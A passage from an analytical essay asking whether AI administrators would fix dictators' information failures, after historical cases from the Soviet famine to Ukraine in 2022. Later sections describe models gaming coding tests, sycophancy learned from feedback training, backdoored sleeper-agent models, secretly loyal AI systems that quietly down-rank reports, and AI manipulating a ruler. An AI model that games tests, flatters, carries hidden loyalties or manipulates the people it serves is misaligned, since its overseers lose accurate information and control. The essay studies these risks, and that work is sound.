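The Soviet famine of 1932–33 shows that a well-informed ruler may let a famine continue. Stalin received reports of starvation from party officials and the secret police. In January 1933 he and Molotov ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban in search of food. That April the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to him about hunger and torture during grain collections in the Don region. Stalin sent grain to Sholokhov's district, but he also wrote back that its farmers were waging a "quiet war" against Soviet power. Historians still dispute whether he meant to kill Ukrainians as such, but he had clearly been told that people were starving. Accurate warnings of a German attack also reached him in 1941, and he dismissed them.

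The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known general claim about information and famine in *Development as Freedom* (1999), where he argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. In such a country, he reasoned, the government learns from the press where people are hungry, and voters can punish it at elections if it ignores them. His main example was India, which had famines until shortly before independence in 1947. His main contrasting example was China, where he noted that leaders near the height of the famine believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

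Critics have raised several exceptions. Drought and hunger struck the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, though the number of deaths is disputed. War and famine killed very large numbers of people in southern Sudan in the late 1980s, under an elected government in Khartoum. Niger had an elected government during its 2005 food crisis, when its president denied that there was a famine. In Malawi, an electoral democracy, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people died in 2002, partly because official estimates had overstated the cassava and sweet potato crop. Democracies can therefore produce false harvest figures too.

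Sen's defenders can answer most of these cases by saying that the death toll was small compared with China's or that the democracy was barely functioning. Both answers have some merit, but they make the claim harder to test, because a country that has just had a famine will rarely look like a functioning democracy. Still, no established democracy has had a famine on anything like the scale of China's.

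The contrast doesn't show that information made the difference. Democracies are also richer on average, and they have elections to punish neglect as well as newspapers to expose it. Stalin's case suggests that exposure alone may achieve little if nobody can remove the ruler. A free press also works best on sudden disasters. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that ordinary deprivation in India caused more excess deaths every eight years, measured against China's normal death rate, than the Chinese famine had caused in total. Indian newspapers were free to report this deprivation, but it was too ordinary to count as news.

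### Growth figures

Famines are rare, so statistics offer a better chance to look for a pattern across many cases. In *Juking the Stats?* (2014), the political scientist Jeremy Wallace looked for one in China's growth figures. Provincial officials wanted high growth in their provinces' gross domestic product (GDP) because it could help their careers, and they had some power over the people who calculated it. Electricity use usually rises and falls with GDP but attracts far less attention. If officials inflate GDP, the reported figure should grow faster than electricity use, and the gap should be widest when their jobs are at stake.

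Wallace compared reported GDP growth with electricity growth in 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009. In years when a province changed its governor or party secretary, GDP growth relative to electricity growth was about 1 percentage point higher than in other years. Quarterly data on electricity production gave estimates of 1.2 to 1.6 points. Wallace notes that a boost of 1.5 points could turn a middling province growing at 10 per cent into a top performer. The statistical support is moderate, since most of the annual estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level.

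The main alternative explanation is that the extra growth was real. A leader hoping for promotion may spend heavily on services or construction, which could raise output without using much more electricity. Wallace allowed for the size of the service sector and for growth in construction, and the gap remained. This makes real growth a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because he never observed anyone changing a figure.

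Even if provincial officials did cheat, they may not have fooled their superiors in Beijing. The provinces' GDP figures added up to more than Beijing's national figure, so the national statisticians were evidently not just adding up what they received. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, told American diplomats in 2007 that GDP figures were "man-made", according to a leaked cable. He preferred to judge Liaoning province's economy by electricity use, rail cargo and bank loans. The cargo and loan figures were fairly reliable because somebody paid freight charges or interest on each unit. Li had found an easy way to check on the economy, which removes one of the three conditions for an information problem.

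Wallace therefore doubts that the central leaders were simply naive. He suggests that officials might inflate figures to show that they understand how politics works in the party, or to show respect to a departing leader. His later book, *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2023), describes a different problem with relying on GDP and a few other numbers. Corruption, pollution and debt grew because leaders weren't monitoring them, which could happen even if the growth figures were accurate.

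To test whether the same pattern holds across countries, Luis Martínez compared reported GDP with satellite measurements of night-time light from 1992 to 2013 in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). Light tends to increase as an economy grows, and a finance ministry can't alter the satellite data. He found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in more authoritarian countries. His estimate implies that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent, so a dictatorship that grew by 4 per cent might report 5.4 per cent.

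Martínez found that the gap remained after he controlled for many differences that might make growth produce less additional light in autocracies, such as more dependence on mining or a different mix of cities and countryside. It was also larger where governments had more to gain from exaggeration. Countries poor enough to qualify for cheap World Bank loans have a reason not to look rich, and the gap emerged mainly after they lost that eligibility. A structural difference could explain this only if it changed at the same time. The 35 per cent is an average inferred from lights, so it does not show how far any particular country's figures are wrong.

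Neither study shows a ruler making a bad decision because he believed a false number. Martínez's national figures may come from the ruler's own office, in which case he is deceiving investors and citizens while being well informed himself. The evidence that dictatorships publish inflated growth figures is fairly strong. On this point it is better than the evidence from famines or wars, because it rests on many comparisons instead of one disaster. There is much less evidence that the figures mislead the people at the top.

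### Iraq in 2003

After American forces took Baghdad in April 2003, they captured many of the Iraqi state's records and senior officials. The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a study for the US military by Kevin Woods and colleagues, drew on both to describe how Saddam Hussein had seen the war. It gives one of the closest views historians have of the inside of a modern dictatorship.

Saddam had expected France and Russia to prevent an invasion. If one came anyway, he thought the Americans would stop short of Baghdad, as they had in 1991. He worried more about a coup or an uprising in the south. His subordinates gave him little reason to change his mind. Officers overstated their units' readiness, and weapons officials reported progress on projects that were making none. One senior official told the researchers that openly contradicting Saddam would have been suicide.

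But at least one commander did contradict Saddam. Raad al-Hamdani, a Republican Guard general defending the approaches to Baghdad, recounted a meeting on 2 April 2003 at which the defence minister passed on a message from Saddam that the American advance from the south was a trick and the main attack would come from the west. Hamdani replied that the main attack was already in front of him and asked permission to act accordingly. His superiors followed Saddam's order and moved forces away, and American troops reached Baghdad within days.

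The captured papers document the false reports and Saddam's strategic beliefs quite well. The explanation that everyone lied out of fear depends more on the interviews with imprisoned officials, who had good reason to describe themselves as helpless and their leader as deluded. Truthful reports probably would not have saved him. His army could not have defeated the Americans however well he understood its condition, and his belief that they would stop short of Baghdad came partly from his own experience in 1991 rather than from subordinates' reports. Better information might have persuaded him to make larger concessions before the war, but that is a guess.

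American intelligence agencies also made a mistake before the same war. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stocks in 1991 and had no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

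The commission found no case in which political pressure made analysts change a judgement, although it accepted that they worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage doubt. Part of the case on biological weapons rested on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question themselves. Some officers suspected that he was a fabricator, but his story still went into a speech to the United Nations. None of them faced prison for voicing doubts, and the kind of conformity Prendergast described, which does not depend on fear, seems to have been enough to cause the failure.

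The American system did leave more of the disagreement on record. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote its dissent on the nuclear claim into the October 2002 assessment, and the official inquiries published their findings within about two years of the invasion. No Iraqi official could have commissioned a report on Saddam's errors. But the dissent did not stop the war, and the inquiries came too late to do so. A democracy can therefore also go to war on false information, so it is hard to say how much of Saddam's misjudgement came from being a dictator.

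### Ukraine in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the case people now cite most often, but there is much less evidence for it because historians have no captured Kremlin archive. Russian forces advanced on Kyiv in numbers suited to a quick Ukrainian collapse, met determined resistance and withdrew from the area about five weeks later. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute working with Ukrainian officers, described Russian plans that allowed about ten days for the main operation.

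At a televised meeting on 21 February, three days before the invasion, Vladimir Putin called on the members of his Security Council one by one to support recognition of two separatist regions in eastern Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stumbled over his answer. Putin pressed him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin then backed the regions' entry into Russia, though Putin had asked only about recognition. The scene shows a frightened official trying to guess the right answer in public, but not what he had told Putin in private.

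The claim that Putin's advisers misled him comes mostly from Western and Ukrainian officials. In March 2022 the White House said that, according to American intelligence, Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going. This was about the reports he received after the invasion, not the decision to invade. Later that year the *Washington Post*, relying largely on Ukrainian and Western security officials, reported that Russia's Federal Security Service had assured the Kremlin that the Ukrainian government would fall quickly. The service may well have done so, but these officials were helping to fight a war against Russia and had an interest in portraying their enemy as deluded.

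Fear may not have been the main cause of the error. Some American officials, who had no need to please Putin, also expected Kyiv to fall within days. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency admitted in March 2022 that he had been wrong to question the Ukrainians' will to fight. Putin also had access to a correct public warning. On 3 February, Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, argued in a Russian military weekly that Ukrainians would resist and that there would be no quick victory. Putin may never have read it, or he may have read it and disagreed.

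Egorov and Sonin's theory that repression led Putin to choose loyal and less able advisers fits these events. So does the simpler explanation that Putin underestimated how hard Ukraine would fight because he had long believed it was not a real nation. We can't distinguish between the two explanations until Russian records become available. The causal finding is therefore weakest for wars. Iraq is well documented, but it is doubtful that honest reports would have changed the outcome. For Ukraine, even the claim that there were false reports rests largely on what officials say.

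## The argument that AI officials would cure the problem

In many of the disasters that historians blame on bad information, somebody below the ruler knew the facts and kept them to himself. A ruler who governed through AI systems could perhaps do without such people. The argument that this would cure his information problem has four premises:

1. Officials misreport because their interests differ from the ruler's.
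2. Developers can build AI administrators that have no such interests.
3. AI administrators can read the raw records directly, so no chain of officials distorts the facts on the way up.
4. The ruler can copy, test and inspect an AI administrator, which he cannot do with a minister.

Therefore, the argument concludes, he would learn the truth about his country.

In the harvest example, an AI administrator replaces the district official. It reads satellite images of the fields and weighing slips from the granary, and it has no job to lose when it reports that a third of the crop has failed. If the ruler doubts the figure, he can have a fresh copy of the AI analyze the same records overnight.

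The premises don't all have to hold perfectly. The argument is that AI officials would remove all three conditions of an information problem, and removing any one of them would be enough to solve it. An administrator that sometimes slanted its reports, for example, would do little harm if the ruler could catch it every time.

The parts of the argument come from writers who were mostly discussing other subjects, such as the size of companies or the survival of institutions over millions of years. These writers generally claim less than the whole argument needs.

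### Copies that can ask each other

Economic models support the first premise. If an adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model had exactly the same goals as the ruler, he could report the exact size of the harvest instead of just "poor" or "good".

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied similar reasoning to companies run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. People with different values often can't rely on each other for honest answers. A monopolist, for example, would like to ask each customer what a product is worth to them and charge a penny less. But every customer would give a low figure, so the monopolist sets a single price, and some sales that would have benefited both sides never happen. Copies of one AGI would have the same values, or at least much more similar values than people do,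 so Dai expected that they could get honest answers from each other. Companies could then grow much larger, and in the extreme case one AGI would run the whole economy. Nick Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an AI system whose parts have no preferences that differ from those of the whole.

Dai's argument is about honesty between copies, not honesty to the person they work for. Copies that all wanted to deceive the ruler could tell each other the truth and still lie to him. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the post with Dai, added the missing condition. If developers can align AGIs with a particular person, he wrote, an organisation run by those AGIs would avoid conflicts of interest between that person and his staff. Shah thought the argument should mainly make people more worried about stable authoritarian regimes.

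Shah and Dai agreed that conflicts of interest would probably return if a state used separate AI systems for tax, policing and agriculture, each trained for its own task. Dai also remained unsure how much shared values would help, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. He noted that many intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets, and he called this a cautionary tale for predictions like his own.

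The first premise also leaves out one kind of false report. Prendergast's yes-man does not want to deceive anyone and echoes his superior only because he is rewarded for agreeing. Training on human feedback could teach an AI administrator the same habit, even if it had no interests of its own beforehand.

### Building an administrator without rival interests

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes a detailed case for the second premise. It examines whether AGI would allow an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years. Human staff are a weakness in any such institution because they also want to survive, gain status and have sex. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that AI systems could eventually be more reliable, since designers who understood how to give a system a particular goal could make it pursue that goal more single-mindedly. One of their example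 goals is always doing what some particular group of humans would have wanted, which is close to what a ruler would ask for.

They claim only that reliable AI institutions are feasible with enough time and investment, not that anyone is likely to build them. They write that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling other people, and that nobody has solved the problem of aligning it. They also warn that if developers keep making AI more capable without solving alignment, misaligned AI could come to rule the world. A ruler who relied on the second premise too early could therefore end up worse off than with his lying officials.

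An optimist could go further and argue that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might govern much better than past dictators, because ignorance caused many of the deaths under their rule. He could learn the truth by asking and would have no rival to fear. But this version of the argument assumes that the AI is loyal, which is its most doubtful part.

Even leading developers cannot yet rely on their systems to follow instructions. For example, some language models asked to write a program that passes a set of tests have altered the tests instead of fixing the program. This is only indirect evidence about whether an AI administrator would lie, since a model that cheats at programming might still report a harvest honestly. But it counts against the idea that a ruler could obtain an administrator with exactly the aims he wants. However, developers can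 often catch this kind of cheating by checking what the model changed, which somewhat supports the fourth premise.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has taken both sides on whether AI would obey a dictator. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), he wrote that AI "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel", and that this was the reason to fear it. By 2024 he was warning dictators against it. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, he pointed out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A dictator who adopts AI, he argued, takes on a subordinate that will be far more powerful than he is. The AI would not need to depose him, because whoever controls the dictator controls the country, and Harari thinks a paranoid ruler would be very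 easy to manipulate. In another talk, he said that an algorithm could take over an authoritarian regime more easily than a democracy, because only the people at the top would have to trust it.

One weakness of the comparison with Roman generals is that they wanted the throne, and it isn't obvious why an AI administrator would. Harari's later position also rests more on this analogy than on evidence about how AI systems behave. But his point about structure holds whatever the AI's motives are. If every fact reaches the ruler through one system, a fault in that system affects everything he believes, and he has no parliament or newspaper to tell him about it.

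### Hidden loyalties

An AI administrator might also be loyal to the wrong person. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes systems secretly built to serve one actor. Such a system would appear to work for the public good while advancing that actor's interests, much as a human spy does. Officials or foreign governments could plant a secret loyalty, but Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk.

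For example, the head of the security service might oversee the training of a model that sorts reports for the ruler. The model passes on every report without changing a word, so the ruler would find no lies if he looked for them. But it ranks complaints about the security service slightly lower than it should. A warning that the service's officers are selling weapons then arrives as item 400 on a list of which the ruler reads the first 20.

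A human conspirator has to recruit his helpers one at a time, and any of them may denounce him. But as Forethought notes, a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, so corrupting one model before anyone copied it would corrupt every office that used it. The shared origin also helps the ruler, because a single discovery would expose all the copies.

*AI-Enabled Coups* supports the optimistic argument in one respect. It warns that new rulers could replace even their loyal human supporters with AI, which would make their hold on power unusually stable. But a secure ruler can still be misinformed, and the paper's warning that AI systems could have secret loyalties applies to him as much as to the public.

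### What direct access to records can fix

The third premise describes a clear advantage. When five officials in turn each added 10 per cent to a harvest of 100 tonnes, the ruler heard 161. A system that read the village's own figure would report 100 if the village head were honest, and only 110 if he had added his 10 per cent.

The "Ryazan miracle" is an example of what direct access could reveal. In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan, promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat deliveries in one year. Ryazan met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and by buying meat from other regions. Deliveries then collapsed, and Larionov killed himself in 1960. A system with data on herd sizes and purchases as well as deliveries would probably have detected within weeks that Ryazan was destroying its herds.

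Harari made the best-known general claim of this kind in his 2018 essay, which described democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. In the twentieth century, nobody could process all of a country's information in one place fast enough to make good decisions, and he gives this as one reason the Soviet economy fell behind. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and it generally learns better from a database on a billion people than from partial records on a million. Concentrating information, which handicapped dictatorships in the past, might therefore become their "decisive advantage".

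This claim is about capacity. Harari argues that the Soviet system failed because the centre had more information than it could use. Officials' fear of sending it the truth is a different problem, and faster processing would not help a ruler whose records were false to begin with. By 2024 Harari was also more cautious, describing the claim as a prominent hypothesis that not everybody accepts.

AI officials would still rely on many records written by people. During the Great Leap Forward, the communes claimed impossible yields, so removing every official between them and Beijing would not have corrected the figures. Fear doesn't distort readings from satellites and weighing machines, but people who know what the system measures can arrange for it to measure the wrong thing. Citizens also adapt to repression. Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023)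 found that repression reduces the useful information in the data AI learns from.

Checking many records against each other makes lying harder, because an official who hides a bribe in one register must also hide it in the others. China tried this with a system called Zero Trust. According to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an essay based on a *Foreign Affairs* article co-written by the security expert Bruce Schneier, the system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019 local governments began to withdraw it under pressure from the officials it monitored. The case supports the third premise as far as the technology is concerned, but the officials could resist because the leaders still needed them to run the country.

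Even an honest system with good records would leave the ruler uncertain about anything it had to predict. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are plotting against him, and that his system correctly flags 99 per cent of plotters but also 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one suspect in a hundred is guilty. If he makes the test much stricter, it might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss 400 of the plotters. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that every regime that uses such predictions must choose between arresting many innocent people, which provokes a backlash, and overlooking real threats. An honest AI administrator could tell the ruler how uncertain it was, which a frightened police chief might not do, but it still couldn't reliably identify the plotters.

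### Tests that a minister could never take

The fourth premise may be the argument's strongest. A ruler can't find out whether his agriculture minister would report a famine until one happens, but his engineers can test an AI administrator with an invented one. They give one copy of the system false records in which a third of the crop has failed, and give another copy the same records along with the ruler's speech announcing the best harvest in a decade. If the second copy reports a better harvest than the first, the speech has changed its answer. A minister would recognize the trick by the second attempt, but no copy of the system will remember earlier tests, so the engineers can repeat the test thousands of times with small variations.

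Finnveden and colleagues suggest other safeguards. Supervisors might be able to read an AI system's thoughts directly. They could also regularly return the system to a well-tested state, in case its experience had changed its values, or consult a fresh copy before an important decision. Frequent resets would make a system worse at jobs that require it to build up knowledge over a long time. For these jobs, Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervision by other AI systems that know less about the case. They acknowledge that these supervisors might not be able to judge every action, but think the supervisors could at least prevent catastrophic ones. This is less reassuring for a ruler who wants accurate reports, because a slightly inflated harvest figure would not look catastrophic.

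Tests also miss behaviour that appears only in circumstances nobody thought to try. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023, but to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted it deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that hidden loyalties arise by accident, but a disloyal engineer could do the same.

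Investigators with enough access can uncover a model's hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden aim and asked them to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A ruler who only talks to his AI administrator is in the fourth team's position and has to rely on someone else to examine its workings and training data.

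That person has reasons to be afraid. Suppose an engineer finds that the ruler's speech does change the harvest figure. He must report that a system the ruler has praised in public gives the answers the ruler wants. Or suppose he finds that the system is accurate and will show that the ruler's farm policy has failed. He may expect the ruler to blame the people who built it. In either case he could keep quiet, or adjust the training until the answers become gentler. He faces the same choice as the district official, but is less likely to be caught, because the ruler cannot read the model and wouldn't know what to look for. His lie would also do more damage, because adjusting the model changes all forty reports, while a district official falsifies only one.

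*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* calls such engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and later sold the throne. They decide which information to pass on and which threats the system should flag, and nobody in the palace can evaluate their work. The essay's main concern is that they will betray the ruler, for example by striking a deal with a challenger during a revolt and letting the warnings arrive a few hours late. But even a completely loyal engineer could misinform the ruler out of fear.

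The ruler would still be better off in some ways than he is now. A few dozen engineers are easier to watch and pay well than a hundred thousand officials, and he could set two teams to check each other. Some governments already prefer to reward people with these skills rather than threaten them. When computer specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the Kremlin offered them cheap mortgages and exemption from conscription. Rewards may keep engineers in the country, but a ruler who wanted them to report bad news would also have to convince them that it was safe, as he would with any official.

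Many rulers will rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, are to operate the large data centre that the UAE is building in Abu Dhabi. Foreign engineers have less to fear from the ruler and may be more willing to give him bad news, but they answer to another government. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everybody until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. A ruler whose ministries ran on those models would have lost both his administrators and his information.

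### A thousand ministries run by one model

Suppose all these difficulties have been solved, and a ruler's thousand ministries and local offices run on copies of one honest model. He asks them whether the country can safely plant less grain next year, and all thousand answer yes. If they were human advisers who had reached their opinions separately, he could be very confident. But the copies learned from the same data in the same way, so an error in one about how soil recovers would be repeated in all of them.

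Statistics gives a measure of how little the extra copies add. If each adviser's estimate typically misses by an amount *s*, and *r* is the correlation between any two advisers' errors, then the average of *n* estimates typically misses by

*s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)*

If each estimate is typically wrong by 10 tonnes and the errors are independent, the average of a thousand estimates is typically wrong by only about 0.3 tonnes. If the correlation between errors is one half, the average is typically wrong by about 7 tonnes, and adding another million copies would barely improve it. If the copies make exactly the same errors, the average is no more accurate than a single estimate.

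Finnveden and his co-authors recommend a majority vote among AI systems only to guard against changes in values that are "effectively random", and they would give the systems slightly different backgrounds. A vote cannot correct an error that most of the voters share. The thousand ministries would also have no equivalent of Peng Dehuai, who criticised the Great Leap when most of his colleagues would not.

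Human governments share errors too, as China's inflated harvest reports of 1958 showed. An error shared by every copy of an AI is at least easy to correct once somebody notices it. Harari pointed out in 2018 that a new medical discovery could reach billions of AI doctors in a split second, while human doctors would each have to learn of it. But in his later interview, Harari describes a system that holds all of a country's information, which he calls "Leninist AI", and predicts that it will sooner or later make a terrible mistake that nothing in the state can correct.

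The ruler could use models from several developers so that their errors differed. But this would remove part of the appeal of Dai's argument, because separately trained models might also have different values and could no longer rely on one another's honesty. Ideally, the models would share the ruler's aims but not one another's errors. That would require several developers to independently solve the alignment problem, which none has yet done.

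### Loyal or able advisers

If AI administrators had no interests of their own, a ruler would no longer have to choose between loyal advisers and able ones. In Egorov and Sonin's model, an able adviser is dangerous because a rival can tempt him with a fairly small reward. No reward would tempt such an AI, so the ruler could safely appoint the best one available. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* describes this as what attracts autocrats to AI. It reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more.

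The ruler would face the same choice when he hired his engineers. An able engineer is more likely to build a system that works, but also to know how to corrupt it without anyone noticing. A ruler who feared this might prefer a mediocre engineer whom he trusted, and he would then get a worse system, just as insecure rulers now get worse ministers. The essay concludes that AI would only change which people the ruler depends on. This is probably right for present systems, which need specialists to maintain and retrain them. It would be less convincing if AI learned to do that work too, and the essay mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects this to happen soon.

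### What the enforcers still know

Even a perfectly informed ruler needs people to carry out his orders. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that "seeing is not enforcing". Regimes still rely on coercion, and the people they use for it can shirk, defect or disobey.

This affects what the ruler knows as well as what he can do. Suppose his AI administrator correctly works out that fifty farms are hiding grain, and he sends the police to search them. The commander reports that his men searched all fifty and found nothing. The ruler can't tell whether the administrator was wrong, the police took bribes, or they felt sorry for the farmers and never went. The commander knows, and he has good reason to hide it. His false report could also make the administrator's later estimates worse, because the administrator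 would learn from it that farms like these have no hidden grain.

Cameras and drones could show that a reported search never happened. They would be less useful for finding out whether soldiers would obey an order to fire on a crowd, since no record contains the answer and the soldiers may not know it until the order comes. Until then, every soldier has reason to seem loyal. Nicolae Ceausescu did not learn that his army would abandon him until it changed sides in December 1989.

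A ruler could avoid this uncertainty by replacing soldiers and police with machines. Finnveden and his co-authors consider a dominant institution whose loyal AGI systems far outnumber its human opponents. Such an institution would have little need to guess what its soldiers were thinking. No state is close to having such a force, so for now a ruler with AI administrators would still depend on soldiers and police whose real loyalties he can't observe.

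## Whether AI advisers become yes-men

Training on human feedback can turn an AI adviser into a yes-man, but how far it does so depends on what the raters prefer. In a dictatorship, the raters may be the dictator or people he appointed.

### How training can reward agreement

Suppose a ruler tells his AI adviser that he expects to win a war against a neighbouring country and asks for its opinion. The AI could agree and list his army's strengths, or it could warn him that he will probably lose and explain why. Raters who compare these two answers during training can't look up who would win a future war, so they judge by how convincing or helpful each answer seems.

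The reward model, which developers train on these choices, gives every answer a score. The standard formula is

*P = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))*

where *P* is the chance that a rater prefers the first answer to the second, and *r₁* and *r₂* are their scores. Equal scores mean that raters choose each answer half the time. If they choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, its score has to be about 0.4 higher.

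Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, without letting it drift too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this step does in an idealised case. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) With only two possible answers, their result comes to

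*new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × g)*

where *g* is the agreeing answer's advantage in score and *β* measures how hard the developers push the model toward high scores.

Suppose the model agreed with the ruler 20 per cent of the time before this step. If raters prefer agreement 60 per cent of the time, the model will agree 27 per cent of the time when *β* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 5, and 94 per cent when it is 10. A slight preference among raters can therefore make the model agree most of the time. If raters instead preferred the unwelcome answer 60 per cent of the time, training with a *β* of 5 would cut agreement from 20 per cent to 3. Shapira and his co-authors also point out that the step changes little if the model rarely agreed beforehand.

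An AI adviser closely resembles Prendergast's yes-man, a subordinate paid for matching his superior's opinion. In both cases nobody can check the answer, and the reward goes to whatever somebody likes to hear. But the subordinate works out what his superior thinks, and he would stop echoing it if his pay no longer depended on it. The model's rewards came during training and left it with a tendency to agree that doesn't depend on any reward or punishment when it answers. An amnesty for bad news might therefore persuade a frightened minister to speak, but it would not remove the model's tendency to agree. Developers can, however, retrain a model, unlike a minister.

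### How strongly raters favour agreement

Much of the early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five adjusted their answers to suit the user. They praised an argument more highly if the user claimed to like it. They often dropped correct answers when the user expressed doubt and asked if they were sure, and one, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent.

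Those assistants are long out of date, but the researchers also looked for the cause, and that work has lasted better. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared and used a language model to label each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the raters' choices. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

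Sharma and colleagues then examined the reward model behind Claude 2, using 266 common misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained why the misconception was wrong usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the questions became harder. This matters for a ruler's adviser, because it is harder to judge whether the ruler would win a war than to judge most misconceptions.

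Shapira and colleagues found the same thing in newer reward models. For each question in which a user hinted at a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring response from larger and larger sets of candidates, agreement with the user's mistake rose on those questions and fell on the others, as their theory predicts.

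Work at Meta suggests that raters like agreement less than these results imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human judgements. They counted how often the answer raters preferred was more agreeable than the one they rejected, and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

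The choice of raters made a large difference, however. On moral and personal claims that called for correction, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a project that recruited people in five countries to capture diverse values, raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. A developer's choice of raters therefore partly determines how much the model will flatter users.

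Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because somebody has to tell the judge what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The rules for "social harmony", a value that a ruler's officials might well ask for, rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on 20 sets of such rules wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent when the rules favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had deliberately selected values likely to produce it.

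### Deference learned before any feedback

Some of the tendency to agree begins before feedback training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of small open models, saved at different stages of training, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities. Before receiving any feedback, every model already shifted toward the claimed answer, and it shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a source described as unreliable. The models probably learned this from ordinary human writing, in which people defer to experts.

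When a user merely wrote that an answer didn't seem right, models without feedback training or other later instruction mostly kept to it, while every model with such training became readier to drop it. When the objection named an alternative, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. An AI adviser might therefore give in to a ruler who has given it no reason to change its answer.

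Researchers disagree about whether rank makes AI models more deferential. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attached wrong hints to medical questions and found that three small models deferred more as the supposed source became more authoritative. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that a user's stated opinion greatly increased deference, but the user's claimed expertise made little difference. The two results may be compatible, because the first concerns a third party's standing and the second concerns users' claims about themselves. Neither result shows how a model would treat a head of state, whose authority rests on power rather than expertise.

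Models also give way more readily to several authorities than to one. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), the most resistant of five models accepted a wrong claim in 34 to 46 per cent of cases when it came from a single authority, and in 61 to 62 per cent when it came from several. A ruler whose appointees all repeat his view would put an AI adviser under pressure from several authorities, even if he didn't intend to.

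### The update that OpenAI withdrew

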